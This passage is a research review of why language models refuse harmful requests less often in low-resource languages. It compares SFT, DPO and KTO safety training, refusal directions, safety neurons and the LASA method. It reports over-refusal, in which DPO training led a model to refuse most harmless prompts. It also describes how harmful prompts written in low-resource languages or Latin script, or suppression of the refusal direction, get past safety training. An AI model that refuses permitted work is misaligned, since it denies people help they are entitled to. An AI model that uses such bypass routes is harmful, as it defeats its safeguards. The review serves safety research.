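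After SFT alone, the model refused nearly all unsafe prompts and very few harmless ones. DPO made it refuse more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. But the methods did not use the same data. SFT and KTO also trained on good answers to harmless prompts. DPO could not use these because it needs a worse answer to pair with each good one, and the harmless prompts had none. When KTO was also trained without harmless prompts, its refusal rate on harmless test prompts rose from 1.0% to 30.6%. The missing data therefore seems to have caused the excessive refusals more than the DPO loss did.

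The toxicity figures are less useful. After SFT, 98.5% of the replies to unsafe prompts were refusals and 9.8% were toxic, so at least 8.3% counted as both. The toxicity detector may have flagged refusals that repeated offensive words from the prompt. Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but their best model's toxicity rate fell by only 83%. The 99% figure fits the drop in the share of unsafe prompts that the model did not refuse, from 90.7% to 0.4%.

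Lim and colleagues ran only one safety test outside Singlish. It used English statements about minority groups, and DPO produced fewer toxic replies than SFT (6.1% against 9.8%). A model that refuses most harmless prompts would probably also do well on this test.

The 700 pairs that Zhao and colleagues used contained only harmful prompts, as did the training data that led to excessive refusals in Singlish. Their tests of ordinary conversation showed no loss of quality after DPO. But ordinary questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so those tests could easily have missed excessive refusals.

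## Does the model miss the harm in other languages, or fail to act on it?

Llama 3 reliably refused harmful Swahili requests after self-distillation, so something other than poor Swahili must have limited SFT and DPO. Researchers who study models' internal vectors offer two explanations. One is that the harm in a Swahili request shows up clearly in the model's vectors but doesn't trigger a refusal. The other is that the internal signal that triggers refusals in English hardly appears when the request is in another language.

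### Refusal directions and how researchers measure them

Each layer of a model represents a prompt as a vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers record these vectors for many harmful and many harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

v = average vector of harmful prompts − average vector of harmless prompts

The result, v, points from harmless to harmful. The score of a new prompt x is then

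s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the prompt's own vector and v usually has its length set to 1. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work the later studies build on, found that such a direction also influences what the model does. Strengthening it can make a model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Hence the name "refusal direction".

Researchers measure how well the scores separate the two kinds of prompts by calculating the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose that in English harmful prompts score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful Swahili prompts score about 4 and harmless ones about −1, the AUC in Swahili is still 1, but the model refuses none of these prompts. A high AUC shows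 that the model contains a signal of harm, but not that the signal is strong enough to cause a refusal or that the model uses it at all.

### Directions shared across languages

In 2025, Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to build PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that they found the refusal direction computed from English prompts controls refusal almost perfectly in most of the other languages, and that directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai work about as well. They attributed the remaining failures to the model's internal representations, in which harmful and harmless prompts are often close together outside English.

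Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-14B. She reports a silhouette score, which measures how far apart the harmful and harmless prompts lie. Each prompt's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and b is the average distance to prompts of the other kind. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap.

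| Language | Harmful prompts not refused (%) | After adding the English direction (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

Adding the English direction cut the failures by more than half even in Tajik and Bashkir, so the later parts of the model can still produce refusals in these languages if something triggers them. Directions computed from Tajik or Bashkir prompts had little effect on refusal in English and no reliable effect in Tajik or Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree and holds mainly among languages in which the model already refuses. This is partly to be expected from the method, because subtracting the averages of two overlapping groups gives mostly noise.

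### Harm that leaves a trace but causes no refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides the best evidence that models fail to act on harm they represent. The study extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones, and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3% and Qwen 28.8%.

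Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from the ten high-resource languages together and used it to score prompts in the others. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource ones, as in the invented Swahili example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger amount. This may also explain part of Ivanova's result, if the amount that was enough for Belarusian was too small for Tajik.

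They then built a fix that doesn't change the model's parameters. A small classifier uses the internal vector to label the prompt harmful or harmless. The system strengthens the direction if the prompt is labeled harmful and suppresses it otherwise. They set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. Refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

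The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In 94% of Gemma's, the classifier had mistaken the harmful prompt for a harmless one. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly identified the prompt as harmful and the system had strengthened the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. Llama's failures split evenly between the two causes. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, because Qwen's remaining failures are mostly failures to act, but Gemma's are mostly failures of detection, at least for this classifier.

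The harmless prompts are a further weakness. In PolyRefuse they come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, while the harmful ones come from AdvBench and similar sets, so a direction could separate the two partly by subject or style. For a stricter comparison in *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length, changing only the harmful phrases. Their probes, which are classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors, reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in the first three tiers of languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers of all three models. Aziz and colleagues tested two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and also included Yoruba. Some of the separation they found in Yoruba may therefore reflect the type of prompt instead of its harmfulness.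 However, they measured it in middle layers, where the trace may be stronger.

In Ifebi and colleagues' model, refusal occurs when a prompt's score along a certain direction reaches a threshold. The direction is computed from English prompts that the model refused and ones that it answered. In the third tier, which includes Hindi and Swahili, the probes could still detect the harm, but the harmful prompts often scored below the threshold. Ifebi and colleagues therefore describe the refusal mechanism as intact but untriggered. In the lowest tier, the part of the vector that represents harm was nearly perpendicular to its English counterpart, so it could add little to the score. In Guaraní, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely. *Minionese* thus supports a failure to act on detected harm in languages like Hindi, and a loss of the harm signal in Guaraní, Yoruba and Zulu.

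Why a model fails to refuse also depends on how the attacker writes the prompt. Models that refused most plain translations into Korean or Arabic behaved differently when Ifebi and colleagues wrote the prompts in Latin letters. The models' internal signal of harm then collapsed before it could reach the refusal mechanism.

### A refusal signal that hardly carries over

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report a much larger loss. To build their test set, LoDNA, they machine-translated harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety test, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then rewrote each prompt to suit local culture.

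For each language, Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors and measured how much of the English difference it contains:

retained share = (v_English · v_other) / (v_English · v_English)

The share would be 100% if harmful and harmless prompts in another language were as far apart along the English direction as English prompts are. In the invented Swahili example, it is 5/6, or 83%. The table gives the actual shares for the corrected translations, in percent.

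| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the English signal. In half of the twelve cases the share retained was negative, meaning harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. The culturally adapted prompts retained slightly less than the literal ones in ten of the twelve cases, but never by more than about three points, so cultural wording is not the main reason for the loss.

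A small positive share is compatible with the high AUCs of Aziz and colleagues, because even a small gap between harmful and harmless prompts gives a high AUC if scores vary little within each group. The negative shares are harder to reconcile with those AUCs, because the AUC would normally be below 0.5 when harmful prompts score lower on average, and both studies tested Qwen2.5 and Llama on Amharic and Swahili. But the studies used different prompts and computed the direction differently. Oppong and colleagues computed it from English alone and took their main results from the same layer in every model. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose the layer in each model where the direction affected refusal most. If the signal sits in different layers in different models, measuring the same layer in all of them could easily miss it.

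Oppong and colleagues chose to analyze internal vectors instead of replies, so their shares alone can't show how often a model refuses. Aziz and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 refused 38.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic, which fits the Swahili exception. They report that Qwen2.5 also refused more often in Swahili (22.9%) than in Amharic (4.4%), although its retained shares in the two languages are almost the same.

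Oppong and colleagues also suggest that models encode harmful concepts without passing them on to the safety mechanism, which is close to what Aziz and colleagues argue. The two groups disagree mostly about how much of the English signal survives. Aziz and colleagues tested two of the four languages in LoDNA but not Twi or Hausa, so the second explanation could still be right for those two.

### Shared safety neurons and pathways

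In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual neurons behind refusals, rather than a direction that summarises a whole layer. They searched the attention layers, which move information between the tokens of a text, for neurons that matter when a model handles harmful prompts but not when it handles ordinary ones. They call the neurons that a language has in common with English its "shared safety neurons".

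Switching off the shared neurons raised the average attack success rate outside English by 9 to 12 points in Qwen 3 and by about 6 in Llama 3.1, while switching off random neurons raised it by less than 1.5. Refusals in other languages therefore depend on neurons that English also uses. Switching off all of a language's safety neurons raised the rate by much more, 26 to 37 points averaged over all languages including English, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable. Much of the larger effect may come from neurons that English does not share.

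Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in the MLP layers instead and traced the connections between those in neighbouring layers, which they call pathways. Disrupting the pathways shared with English raised Llama 3.1's attack success rate on MultiJail by 10 points and Qwen 3's by 35. In Qwen 3, disrupting this shared subset did slightly more damage than disrupting all of a language's pathways, which is odd if the pathways' contributions to refusal add up.

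Both groups then fine-tuned models on English refusals and their translations, using the ordinary SFT loss but updating only the English safety neurons or pathways, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. They also trained on English data alone, which tests whether refusals learned by SFT spread from English. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, over English and several other languages.

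| Source | Model | AdvBench-X: before | English only | All languages | MultiJail: before | English only | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 7.8 | 42.9 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen 3 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 8.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 30.2 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Miao and colleagues | Gemma 2 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
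| Miao and colleagues | Qwen 3 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

On Llama 3.1, SFT in English alone cut the rate by three quarters on AdvBench-X and by two thirds on MultiJail, across a group of languages that included Bengali, Nepali and Thai. When Shen and colleagues ran English SFT on Llama 2, it barely changed anything outside English. Refusals learned by SFT can evidently spread to other languages, at least in a newer model that already refuses in English.

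English-only training made Gemma 2 far less safe in one study and much safer in the other. The studies updated different parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate two and a half times as high. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. The increase for Qwen 3 on MultiJail in the last row may be an error. Other tables in the same paper show Qwen 3 doing worse on MultiJail than on AdvBench-X before training, so the two starting figures may have been swapped. If so, English-only training barely changed the MultiJail rate.

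Adding translated data helped in every row, but it also multiplied the number of training examples. The gain did not require data in the tested language. When Zhang and colleagues left Bengali out of the multilingual data, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 in Bengali still fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one set of prompts and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. Miao and colleagues held out five languages in turn on Gemma 2, and the average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

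The choice of neurons may matter less than both papers claim. In the first study, updating random neurons on the multilingual data already lowered Llama 3.1's score on AdvBench-X from 30.2% to 5.2%. In the second, ordinary LoRA training matched the pathway method on MultiJail for Gemma 2. The selected units had their clearest advantage on Qwen 3.

### A layer where meaning outweighs language

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, argue that safety training acts on the wrong part of the model. They gave models the same requests in several languages and calculated two silhouette scores at every layer, one with the vectors grouped by meaning and one with them grouped by language. They then picked the layer where the difference is largest:

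chosen layer = the layer that maximises (silhouette by meaning − silhouette by language)

In the early and late layers, vectors cluster by language. In the layer LASA uses, a question about building a bomb has nearly the same vector in English, Swahili and Bengali. This layer lies 44% to 68% of the way through the network, depending on which of the seven tested models is used. LASA trains a small classifier on this layer to detect harmful requests, then trains the model to use the classifier's output when it answers.

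All training data were in English, Chinese and Korean. Yang and colleagues also trained copies of the models on these three languages with SFT, DPO and other methods, which allows a direct comparison of how well each method carries over. The table gives the average attack success rates in Thai, Swahili and Bengali, three of the languages absent from training, on MultiJail and on translations of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. It includes KTO because LASA normally uses a version of KTO's loss.

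| Method | Llama 3.1, MultiJail | Llama 3.1, HarmBench | Qwen2.5, MultiJail | Qwen2.5, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.0 | 50.0 | 28.7 | 51.7 |
| SFT | 18.7 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 28.3 |
| DPO | 12.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 36.7 |
| KTO | 9.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 35.3 |
| LASA | 4.3 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 15.0 |

As in the studies with more training languages, the better method depended on the model. On Llama 3.1, refusal carried over better after DPO than after SFT, mostly because of Swahili, where the MultiJail rate was 19% after DPO and 38% after SFT. On Qwen2.5, the two methods tied on MultiJail, and SFT did better on HarmBench, mostly because of Bengali, where the rate was 16% after SFT and 33% after DPO. Judging from the published rates, each language had about 100 prompts, so gaps this large are unlikely to be chance.

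Yang and colleagues also replaced KTO inside LASA with SFT or ORPO, but did not try DPO. The three versions' rates, averaged over ten languages and both test sets, were between 2.8% and 4.1% across the two models. Without LASA, the rates for the same three methods ranged from 4.4% to 8.5% on Llama 3.1 and from 7.0% to 10.7% on Qwen2.5. The choice of loss made much less difference once a classifier supplied the harm signal.

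These results favour the view that models represent harm in other languages without acting on it. A classifier trained without Swahili recognised enough harmful Swahili requests to cut Qwen2.5's MultiJail rate in that language from 56% to 13%. When the classifier used Llama 3.1's last layer instead, the average rate was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% for KTO without LASA. Harm seems easiest to detect across languages in the middle layers, which fits the late-layer losses that Ifebi and colleagues found in Yoruba and Zulu.

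LASA still requires the model to know some of the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier recognised harmful Swahili requests more accurately when the model scored higher on a general knowledge test in Swahili. Pretraining therefore limits what any such method can achieve, and there is far less text to train on in Twi or Kamba than in Swahili.

### What each explanation predicts for SFT and preference training

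Miao and colleagues give a simple approximation for how training in one language affects another. For a small step on English data only, with learning rate η,

change in the other language's loss ≈ −η (g_English · g_other)

Here g_English and g_other are the gradients of the safety loss in the two languages, which list how the loss responds to each parameter. If the product is positive, a training step that improves refusals in English also improves them in the other language. Miao and colleagues derive this for SFT restricted to the English pathways, but the same approximation works for DPO if the DPO loss replaces the SFT loss.

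If harmful Swahili prompts activate the same units as English ones, only more weakly, the product should be positive but small. Either kind of English training should then partly carry over, and a few examples in the target language should help considerably, as they did when Aziz and colleagues set their classifier's threshold. Developers could also train on English until the model refuses at lower scores, but it might then refuse more harmless English requests. DPO might have some advantage because its loss can keep falling as the harmful answer becomes less likely, even after the refusal is nearly certain. The Llama 3.1 results in *LASA* fit this conjecture, but the Qwen2.5 results don't.

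If the English signal is missing in a language, the product should be close to zero, and English-only training should fail with both SFT and DPO. Shen and colleagues found this in Hausa, Igbo and Kamba. DPO on English pairs would have no advantage, since making a harmful English answer less likely can't change the answer to a Hausa prompt that activates none of the same units. The prediction therefore depends more on the language than on the method. The remedy would be safety data in the language or more pretraining on it.

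None of these seven studies sets out to compare the internals of the same model after supervised training and after preference training. Four of them examine finished chat models. The other three, by Zhang, Miao, Yang and their colleagues, train models with both methods but compare them only by attack success rates. The research on how DPO reduces toxicity examined the internals of models before and after training, but without an SFT copy for comparison. To test the predictions, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same English refusals, one with each method, and then measure how high harmful prompts score in a language such as Swahili and how high a score must be before the model refuses. Higher scores would mean training had strengthened the signal, and a lower threshold would mean it had made the model act on a weaker one.
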